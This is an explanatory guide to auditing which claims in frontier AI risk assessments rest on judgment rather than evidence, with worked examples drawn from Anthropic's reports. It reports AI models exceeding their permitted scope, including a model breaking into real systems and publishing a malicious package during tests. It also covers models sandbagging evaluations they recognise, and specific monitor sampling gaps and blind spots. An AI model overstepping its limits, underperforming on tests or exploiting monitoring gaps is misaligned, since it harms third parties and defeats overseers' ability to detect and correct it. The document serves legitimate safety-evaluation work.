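# Auditing which claims in AI risk assessments rest on judgment rather than evidence

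## What AI risk assessments claim and where judgment enters them

In an AI risk assessment, a developer describes the harm its models could do, sets out its precautions, and concludes whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Several of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models now publish such assessments. The harms they cover are large, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by the models themselves, and nobody can observe them in advance. Every assessment therefore rests partly on tests and records and partly on the beliefs of people at the company or experts it consulted. In an audit of judgment, the auditor separates those parts and works out how much of the conclusion depends on belief.

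### The documents and how they connect

An AI risk assessment starts from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. For example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons.

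When a model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's test results and behaviour, and states there whether the model has reached a threshold. A finding that it has not is called a rule-out, and it can affect which safeguards the developer applies. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold and added no chemical or biological risk beyond that of an earlier model, so it applied the same safeguards it had used before.

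A risk report has a wider scope, combining capabilities, threats and safeguards into an overall assessment. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The company must also explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the current version of the policy, gives its overall ratings in words: "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by models and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

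According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other dangerous industries took it up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it goes to the decision-maker. A safety case covers one system, whereas a framework applies to a whole company. The case must show that the developer followed its framework and also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

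In practice the categories overlap. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman described the company's pilot report on sabotage as the first document from a leading developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control. Yet Anthropic (2025) stated in the report that it was not "load-bearing" under the company's policy, because Anthropic had already determined that the model, Claude Opus 4, did not cross the relevant threshold. That single rule-out meant the policy did not require the report's longer argument.

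### Claim, argument, evidence, defeater

In this invented example, a developer wants to show that its new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. It recruits 40 people with no training in biology, gives 20 the model and 20 an ordinary search engine, and allows each person one day to write a laboratory protocol for growing a harmless stand-in organism. Specialists grade the protocols and find that three from the model group and two from the search engine group are workable.

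"The model cannot help a novice build a weapon" is the *claim*. The grade sheets are *evidence*, meaning observations, measurements or records that others could check and that bear on whether a claim is true. An *argument* has to connect the two. Here the argument is roughly that anyone building a weapon must first work out a protocol, and novices with the model did hardly better at that than novices without it, so the model gives no real help. Developers and researchers sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch of a safety case for basing its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on test evidence, with no reasoning to link them.

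Leaving out the argument from evidence to claim hides the step where doubts most often apply. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. If the graders knew which volunteers had used the model, that would be a defeater for the evidence. The volunteers had a day, while an attacker might have a year. This undermines the step from the grades to the claim, even if the grades are accurate.

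A *judgment* is a belief, estimate, inference or choice that the available evidence does not settle and that another competent person could reasonably make differently. The count of three successes among twenty people is evidence, because anyone with the grade sheets can check it. Concluding from three successes against two that the model gave "no real help" is a judgment, and a shaky one, because the groups are so small. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with the model having raised the success rate by around 25 percentage points, and also with it having had no effect.

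### Five places where judgment enters

In an assessment like this one, the developer uses judgment to choose which threats to consider, infer what a test result implies about real use, estimate quantities nobody has measured, decide how much risk is acceptable, and combine separate findings into one verdict.

Developers choose which threats to assess before they test anything. The invented developer looked at novices working alone on biological weapons, so its results don't cover a trained chemist or a group of ten. Real reports involve the same kind of choice. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight numbered claims about the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the argument for this claim as essentially that the company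 tried hard to think of ways things could go wrong and these eight pathways were the best it could come up with. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a developer who lists eight dangers and prepares an answer to each has learned little about a ninth that it did not think of. This objection is hard to answer with data, because nobody has tested the missing pathway. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the core threats exclude cyberattacks.

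Judgment also enters when assessors infer real-world risk from test results. In a test, a volunteer paid for a day might write a protocol, whereas the real concern is a determined attacker growing a pathogen. The gap can be wider still for cheaper tests, such as automatically graded question sets. These made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's model documentation, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*. Assessors can measure a model's score on such a set, but they have to infer what it implies about a person at a laboratory bench. Bengio and colleagues add a complication peculiar to AI, which is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in real use.

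Some quantities the developer needs are ones nobody has measured. A simple model of the harm in the invented case would be

$$\text{extra attacks per year} = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times (1 - s)$$

where $N$ is the number of novices who try each year, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their chances of success without and with the model, and $s$ is the share of attempts that safeguards stop. The trial bears only on $p_1 - p_0$, and only by proxy. If one analyst guesses 10 attempts a year with 99% stopped, and a colleague guesses 100 attempts with 90% stopped, their answers differ by a factor of one hundred on identical test results. Anthropic's August report has a similar structure for misalignment: it splits each category of risk into the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of harm that precautions fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the decomposition as an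 accounting identity, useful if one could measure the factors.

People who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about whether to accept it. Buhl and colleagues offer, as an illustration, a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people, but no experiment yields that number. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. That conclusion depends on how much one values the benefits relative to the dangers, so someone who valued the benefits less could accept every fact in the report and still disagree.

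Finally, assessors have to combine their findings into an overall conclusion. Say the invented developer also learns that its model outscores most virologists on a written exam, and that a panel of specialists found its advice useful but full of errors. The exam suggests danger, the trial suggests little, and the panel's opinion falls somewhere between, so someone has to decide which finding counts most. Anthropic faced a similar decision in August. Its separate claims about misalignment implied a "very low" risk from the pathways it had covered, but it settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty, a choice Mowshowitz endorsed. Combining findings is especially error-prone when they share an assumption. Several of Anthropic's claims treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as reassuring. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* traces them all to the belief that models are unlikely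 to be able to misbehave without detection, so they would all fail if that belief were wrong.

### Why judgment is not itself a defect

Even a good risk assessment must rely partly on judgment, because nobody can run the catastrophe as an experiment and there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. A mechanical rule does not help much. If a developer announces that it will release any model scoring below 60% on a fixed exam, someone still has to use judgment to choose the exam and the cutoff. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show conclusively whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is.

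Judgment is also a source of information. A specialist who reads a protocol and sees that the third step would kill the culture is using judgment, and the assessment would be worse without it. Judgment should worry a reviewer when a developer presents it as measurement, or when nobody has tried to overturn it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the developer already believed.

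Risk assessments seem to be relying more on judgment, at least at Anthropic. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company called its novel-weapons rule-out "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report, in which Anthropic expresses less confidence about an unreleased model than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability.

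### Factual judgments, value judgments and inductive risk

Judgments differ in what could correct them. The share of misuse attempts that safeguards stop is a matter of fact, so a guess about it can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's February report listed real-time classifiers, which block help with weapons, among the company's current protections. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that these classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Checking the logs in February could have revealed this gap.

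Setting the limit at one in ten million is a value judgment, so no log can show that it was wrong. The decision needs to be made by someone with legitimate standing to accept a risk on behalf of the people who would bear it, and a virologist's training does not confer that standing. Under Anthropic's policy, two company officers normally make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve when the case relies heavily on other developers' models being risky anyway. It is reasonable to question whether any arrangement inside a company is sufficient when outsiders bear the risk, and more testing of models will not settle that question.

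The two kinds of judgment are harder to separate than they may sound. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we should be far more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

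A little arithmetic shows the effect. Let $p$ be the probability that the model really does help novices, $L$ the loss from releasing it if it does, and $D$ the loss from withholding it if it does not. On a simple expected-cost view, release is the better choice only when $pL < (1-p)D$, that is, when

$$p < \frac{D}{D + L}$$

If a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the developer may release the model when the probability that it can help a novice is below about 9%. If a wrongful release is a thousand times as bad, that threshold drops to about 0.1%. So a developer who writes "the model cannot help a novice" because the probability is 5% has reported a fact but also applied an unstated judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

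Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which raises the same problem. Heather Douglas extended the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using studies of dioxin and cancer in rats in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides. She argued that classifying a borderline slide already involves choosing between risking a false alarm and risking a missed danger, long before anyone states a conclusion. The specialists grading borderline protocols in the invented trial face the same choice. In later work, Douglas held that values may properly affect how much evidence is enough but may not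 substitute for evidence.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful to an auditor even if Rudner was right that it cannot be followed completely. A developer can state its probability estimate separately from the level of risk it considers tolerable. The rating "very low but not negligible" combines the two, so a reader who disagrees with it cannot tell whether the disagreement is about the model or about how much risk is tolerable.

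### What the auditor asks

For each claim that matters, an auditor wants to know whether it rests on judgment, whose judgment it is, how much of the conclusion depends on it, and how anyone has tested it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic presents its finding that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold as a judgment, held "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, traced the finding largely to subjective evaluations involving perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of them on chemical weapons. Much depends on the finding because Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards for the related model Claude Fable 5.1. The reviewers found no sign that any third party had checked the finding before release.

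They nevertheless agreed that the model probably falls short of the threshold. They objected to the support for the claim, which an auditor has to separate from whether the claim is true. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different claim, the "very low" risk from automated research in Anthropic's February report, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. A reader who accepts the rating is therefore relying on Anthropic's judgment more than the published argument justifies, although the finding does not show that the risk is high.

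## Mapping the claims and grading what supports them

Before objecting that a claim lacks support, a reviewer has to find out what the support is, which is slow in a long document. In Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report, Claim 1 begins on page 27 and the company's main reservation about it comes on page 67. A *claim map* is a diagram or table that brings the two together, showing which claims support which others and what supports the most basic ones.

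### Drawing the map

A reviewer starts by writing the top claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false, and specifies the models, uses and harms it covers and the date it extends to. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) begins by restating Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible, then adds that Anthropic applies the same conclusion to future models within a specified scope. A reviewer who missed that extension might take tests on Opus 4 as direct evidence for the whole claim, when they are evidence about later models only by analogy.

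The reviewer next lists the sub-claims, which are the developer's reasons for the top claim, again as full sentences. In its February report, Anthropic headed its first two claims "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment". Those are topics, which can't be true or false, so a reviewer has to look for the actual claims in the text underneath. The August headings are full claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The reviewer should copy the hedges exactly, because "very unlikely" needs more support than "somewhat unlikely".

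For each step, the reviewer then asks why the sub-claims, if true, would make the claim above them true. Often a premise is missing, and the reviewer writes it in and marks it as an addition. Mowshowitz finds one such gap repeatedly in the August report. He says Anthropic tends to argue that a danger as a whole is unlikely because its clearest form is unlikely. The missing premise is that most of the danger comes from its clearest form, which few people would accept without an argument once they saw it written down.

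The reviewer follows each branch down to the developer's last claim and attaches whatever support the developer cites for it. The reviewer should describe that support narrowly. In April 2026, three days after publishing a risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system. A map entry that reads only "monitoring, red-teamed" would not show how much of the system was tested.

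The map should also show caveats beside the claims they weaken. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. A reviewer can check for this by matching each item in the limitations section to a claim. In the August report, for example, Anthropic's worry that models may recognise tests more often than it believes belongs beside its claim about what alignment tests found.

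### Argument notations

Safety engineers have standard ways of drawing these maps. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which the British consultancy Adelard developed in the 1990s, claims go in ellipses, evidence goes in rectangles, and arguments go in rounded boxes between them. Each argument explains why the material below it supports the claim above. In the invented trial of novices, the developer's claim would go in the top ellipse, the grade sheets in the rectangle, and the reasoning about protocols in the rounded box. An empty box is easy to notice, so this notation helps a reviewer catch developers who draw a conclusion from a test without explaining why the test supports it.

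Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova later described five common kinds of steps in such arguments. An author can break a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, calculate one quantity from others, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, or connect a claim directly to evidence. The fourth kind deserves particular suspicion in AI risk assessments, because developers test volunteers and draw conclusions about attackers.

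Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation. Its basic symbols are a rectangle for a goal (a claim), a parallelogram for a strategy (how the author argues for the claim) and a circle for a solution (the evidence). It has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. In the invented trial, "a novice is someone with no training in biology" is context, while "attackers work alone" is an assumption. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has yet argued for it. An auditor looking for judgment can go straight to the assumptions and diamonds, if the author drew them honestly.

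An author can follow either notation correctly and still make a bad argument. Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby therefore proposed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0 in 2020. They want each step between claims to be *deductively valid* once its premises are written out, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true.

An episode from July 2026 shows why this is useful. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the test environments connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Part of its reasoning was roughly this:

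- Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.
- Therefore, Claude believed that it was in a simulation.

The argument is valid only with the added premise that a model believes what it writes in its reasoning, and that premise is doubtful. In a later investigation, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier account, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". If someone had written out the premise in July, a reviewer could have questioned it then.

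Writing out premises moves an argument's uncertainty out of the steps and into statements that people can examine, but does not reduce it. A useful premise is one that somebody could investigate separately. Someone could also satisfy the rule by adding the premise "if these sub-claims are true, the top claim is true", but that makes any argument valid and gives the reviewer no new information.

### Grading the support

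After mapping the assessment down to its lowest claims, the reviewer grades the support for each one. A simple scale is enough for a first pass. The examples below come from the invented developer.

| Grade | What stands behind the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Someone measured the thing the claim is about | Graders' counts, for the claim that three of 20 novices wrote a workable protocol |
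| Measurement on a proxy task | Someone measured something related | The same counts, for a claim about building weapons |
| Published literature | Outside researchers reported a finding that readers can check | A paper on how often beginners fail to grow an organism |
| Undisclosed data | The developer has results that outsiders cannot see | "Internal tests show that our filter stops most requests" |
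| Expert opinion | A qualified person believes it | A virologist's view that the third step would fail |
| Analogy | A similar case turned out this way | An earlier model gave novices no real help |
| Bare assumption | The developer cites nothing | Attackers will work alone |

The grader counts appear twice, under different grades, because the grade depends on the claim the evidence is meant to support. The order of the grades is also rough, since a specialist's opinion that addresses the claim can be worth more than a published paper on a different question.

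A single label may be too crude for an important quantity. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz worried that policymakers would treat a guess and a careful measurement alike once both appeared as numbers. Their system, NUSAP, attaches five things to a quantity: a numeral, a unit, a spread, an assessment of reliability and a *pedigree*, which describes how people arrived at the number. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later applied the system to environmental models. Experts scored each quantity from 0 to 4 on several criteria in a *pedigree matrix*.

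Four criteria are enough for a small example. "Proxy" is how closely the quantity measured matches the quantity of interest. "Empirical basis" runs from speculation (0) through educated guesses (1) to a large set of direct measurements (4). "Method" runs from no visible rigour to the best available practice. "Validation" is how well anyone has checked the number against independent measurements. Here is how a reviewer might score two quantities from the invented case.

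| Quantity | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the model improves a novice's chance of building a weapon, taken from the trial | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Share of misuse attempts that safeguards stop, taken from an analyst's guess | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the weaknesses are different. The trial used a respectable method but measured something rather far from weapon-building, so the developer needs a more realistic task. The analyst estimated the right quantity but had almost no data, so the developer needs logs of real attempts. A reviewer should report the separate scores because the totals alone don't show this difference.

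### Likelihood ratios

A grade describes the kind of support a claim has. It does not tell a reviewer how far to change their mind. For that, the usual tool is the *likelihood ratio*:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind. Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation are close to this, because a model would write them if it sincerely believed them or if its reasoning was biased towards finishing its task.

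To use the ratio, a reviewer multiplies it by the odds that the claim was true before seeing the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives an example in which the chance that a model is dangerous has to fall from 3% to about 0.25%. The odds that the model is safe start at 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, and have to reach about 399 to 1. The evidence therefore has to multiply the odds by a little over 12. Greenblatt's ratio of about 13 to 1 is enough, and it lowers the chance of danger to 0.24%.

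A ratio of 13 is hard to reach with a clean test result. Even if a safe model would certainly pass, a dangerous model must pass no more than one time in 13, so the tests must catch it at least 92% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass half the time, the ratio is only 2, and the chance of danger falls from 3% to about 1.5%. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer how often its tests would catch a dangerous model, and how it knows. The number of tests matters much less, because a thousand clean results are little better than one if the model can recognise them all as tests.

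For Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using likelihood ratios to weigh an argument's lowest step, from evidence to claim. Evidence almost never proves a claim outright, so this step cannot be deductively valid in the way the higher ones can. The ratio measures how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

### The misalignment argument in the August 2026 report

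Anthropic numbered the claims in the misalignment part of its August report, so much of the mapping is already done for a reviewer. The top claim is that the risk is "low", where risk means the total expected catastrophic harm, after precautions, from misalignment in Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The report covers events up to July 15, 2026 and excludes harm from honest mistakes or sloppy code. Mowshowitz thinks the report excludes too much. He points to failures at OpenAI that ended in the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says most of the harm he saw there was incidental.

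Anthropic splits the risk into harm through eight pathways it has identified, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. The eight pathways include undermining safety research, planting flaws in code for future models to exploit, and a model copying itself to outside computers. The company then divides the risk from these pathways by type of misalignment. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it exists. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only under conditions so narrow that testing could plausibly miss them.

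These divisions are true by definition, and so is the formula that multiplies probability, harm and the share of harm that precautions fail to stop. They therefore need no evidence, which leaves the claims about the size of each part to carry the whole argument. A reviewer might grade the main ones like this:

| Claim | What Anthropic relies on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Measurement on a proxy task |
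| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour, which staff interpret as attempts to complete tasks | Direct observation, then expert opinion |
| 3.1. Earlier models suggest that pervasive misalignment is unlikely | Experience with those models | Analogy |
| 3.2. Deliberately misaligned models suggest that it is somewhat unlikely | Training experiments | Measurement on a proxy task, then analogy |
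| 3.3. Training is somewhat unlikely to have produced it | Staff knowledge of the training process | Undisclosed data and expert opinion |
| 3.4. The alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Tests of the models' behaviour | Measurement on a proxy task |
| 4. Expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the arguments for Claim 3 | Mostly analogy and expert opinion |
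| 5.1. Precautions are likely to stop most kinds of reversible harm from internal use | Tests of monitoring and a chain of four steps | Measurement on a proxy task, plus assumptions |
| 6. Precautions are somewhat likely to limit harm from pervasive misalignment | A short argument | Expert opinion |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | A search by staff for possible pathways | Expert opinion |
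| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low | Reasoning about difficulty and motive | Expert opinion |

Tests support Claims 1, 3.4 and 5.1. Claims 4, 6, 7 and 8 rest mainly on what people at Anthropic believe. Page counts follow a similar pattern, with about nine pages for Claim 1 and twelve for Claim 3, but two for Claim 4 and less than one for Claim 6. Mowshowitz summarizes the case for Claim 4 as mostly "our experience suggests this". Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 4 is probably true and objects only to its support.

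Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. It uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on. The evidence comes from tests in which models do badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising or carefully timing harmful actions. These are real measurements, but a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose, so the results are reassuring only if something like Claim 1 is already true. Mowshowitz also raises this problem, though he thinks Claim 1 probably holds for now.

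Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but two of its four sub-claims reach only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is therefore stronger than any of the reasons for it, which is easy to miss in the prose. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are different enough from each other. A reviewer should add that condition to the map as a missing premise. That premise is questionable here because at least two of the four sub-claims, 3.1 and 3.4, depend on Anthropic being able to notice misalignment when it is present.

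Claim 3.1 depends on it most plainly. Written out in full, the argument needs these premises:

- Anthropic has not observed severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models.
- Anthropic would have observed it if it had been there.
- Mythos 5 and Model 2 resemble the earlier models in the ways that matter.

Anthropic can support the first premise from its records. The last premise is an analogy, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The premise about noticing looks weaker after the cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it identified in August.

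Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. It also reports that the models never tried to conceal their actions and never pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the incidents are not examples of the pervasive scheming that most concerns the company. Still, Anthropic overlooked this misbehaviour even though no model was hiding it, so it is hard to be confident that it would have noticed deliberate concealment.

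The incidents also bear on Claim 3.4. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. A badly behaved model is therefore more likely to pass the audit than a reader of the August report would have assumed. If a reviewer had put that chance at one in 13 and now puts it at one in four, a clean audit lowers the chance of danger from Greenblatt's starting figure of 3% to about 0.8%, instead of 0.24%. The one in four is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for the kind of misalignment in Claim 3.

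For Claim 5.1, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors operate, that staff would detect at least one, and that they would then limit the damage. Each step needs its own evidence, and later tests of the monitors bear on detection. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But new monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewer should attach the two results separately, because a general statement that monitoring works would hide the second system's failure in that case.

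No numbered claim on the map gives the size of the harm if it happens. Claim 3 covers how likely unknown pervasive misalignment is, and Claim 6 covers how much of the harm precautions would stop. Anthropic may reasonably have treated the harm as very large, but then the low rating for this branch depends entirely on the other two factors, and Claim 6 goes only as far as "somewhat likely".

Anthropic settled on an overall rating of "low" out of caution, and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents when raising the rating from February's "very low". Mowshowitz notes that Claim 8 already rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall rating could not have been any lower. The overall rating also depends on the premise that several low risks add up to a low risk, which Anthropic's verbal scale cannot establish. Readers could check that premise if the risks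 were given as numbers, but with verbal ratings they have to trust whoever combined them.

### Where maps and grades go wrong

Two careful reviewers can read the same pages and map the claims differently, as Claim 6 shows. Mowshowitz rejects it because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has, by definition, escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have done anything about it. His argument assumes that precautions work only after detection. But Anthropic's precautions include isolating models from other systems and reviewing code before accepting it, and these can limit harm from a model that nobody suspects. A reviewer who lists those precautions under Claim 6 will find more support for it than Mowshowitz did. It is still reasonable to doubt that they would be enough against a model that had fooled everyone.

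Cross-references between claims are also easy to miss. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument that it would catch a model escaping or running unsupervised inside the company refers to Claim 7, which says the threat modelling is sufficient. A reviewer who draws a simple tree will probably put Claim 7 on its own branch and miss that another branch depends on it. An error in Claim 7 would then weaken more of the argument than the tree shows.

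Grades vary too, because grading is itself a judgment. Anthropic introduces Claim 3.2 with the words "Our experience", which sounds like opinion but refers to experiments in which staff deliberately trained misaligned models. One reviewer might grade this evidence as a measurement on a proxy task, while another might call it an analogy because the claim is about models that nobody tried to make misaligned. Both grades are defensible, and the choice affects how weak the branch looks.

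Reviewers' access also limits the grading. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Reviewers who see only the report can examine the developer's reasoning from its test results, but not the underlying transcripts. They should grade a result they cannot inspect as undisclosed data, even when the developer describes a direct measurement.

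The best remedy is for two reviewers to map the document separately and compare their maps before either sees the other's grades. Where they disagree about a missing premise, they can ask the developer which one it meant. The answer may settle what the argument was, but the reviewers still have to decide whether the premise is true.

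## Finding the judgments on which the conclusion depends

A claim map of a long assessment can contain dozens of judgments, many of which could be wrong without much consequence. A reviewer has time to investigate only a few. The ones worth investigating are the *load-bearing judgments*, which would change the conclusion or the decision if they were wrong.

### Delete it, reverse it, move it

A reviewer can test whether the conclusion depends on a judgment by deleting the judgment and checking whether the conclusion still follows. A harsher test is to assume the opposite and work out what happens to the conclusion. If the judgment is a quantity, the reviewer can instead vary it across the range of reasonable experts' estimates.

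Suppose the invented developer will release its model only if it expects fewer than 0.02 extra attacks a year, or one every 50 years. It guesses that 10 novices try each year and that safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and it takes the trial's gap of 5 percentage points at face value. Its estimate is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.005 extra attacks a year, a quarter of the limit. The table changes one judgment at a time.

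| Judgment | Developer's value | Another defensible value | Extra attacks per year after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workable protocols in the model group, depending on how graders treat a borderline one | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.01 |
| Novices who try each year | 10 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | 99% | 90% | 0.05 |

Changing how the borderline protocol is graded does not, by itself, change the release decision. The decision does depend on the number of novices and the strength of the safeguards, because changing either one can take the estimate over the limit. Testing one judgment at a time can still miss combinations that exceed the limit. With 25 novices a year instead of 10, the estimate is 0.0125, which is acceptable, but adding the more generous grading raises it to 0.025, which is not.

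Deletion and reversal suit judgments that are not quantities, such as "attackers work alone". If the reviewer deletes that assumption, the trial is still evidence about lone novices, but the developer can no longer draw a conclusion from it about attackers in general. If the reviewer reverses it and assumes that attackers work in teams, the developer would need another trial to find out how much danger there would be.

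The range test is also useful on real claims. In Claim 5.1 of its August report, Anthropic relies on the idea that a misaligned model would make many harmful attempts and that staff would detect at least one. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, one of the company's monitors samples 25% of the consequential actions that models take in common coding setups. It samples only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a monitor samples a share $r$ of actions at random and recognises every harmful one it sees, its chance of catching at least one of $k$ harmful actions is

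$$1 - (1 - r)^k$$

If a model takes ten harmful actions, the chance of the monitor catching at least one is 94% at the higher sampling rate and 2% at the lower one. At the lower rate, a model would have to make about 350 attempts before the monitor had an even chance of catching one. So the judgment that a model would make "many" attempts matters little for the coding setups but a great deal elsewhere. The real chances are somewhat better because other monitors cover some of the same traffic. Still, ai.rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred on the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

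### Assumption-Based Planning and the key assumptions check

Military planners have used a version of these tests for decades. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when some of the Army's oldest assumptions were failing. They published the method in 1993, and Dewar expanded it into a book in 2002. He calls an assumption load-bearing if its failure would require significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the plan's lifetime. Planners don't need to monitor assumptions that are load-bearing but not vulnerable, such as the assumption that the laws of chemistry will hold.

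The method has five steps, which the invented developer could apply to its belief that safeguards stop 99% of attempts:

1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** The 99% is one, as the table showed.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** Someone could publish a way around the safeguards, so this assumption could plausibly fail within months.
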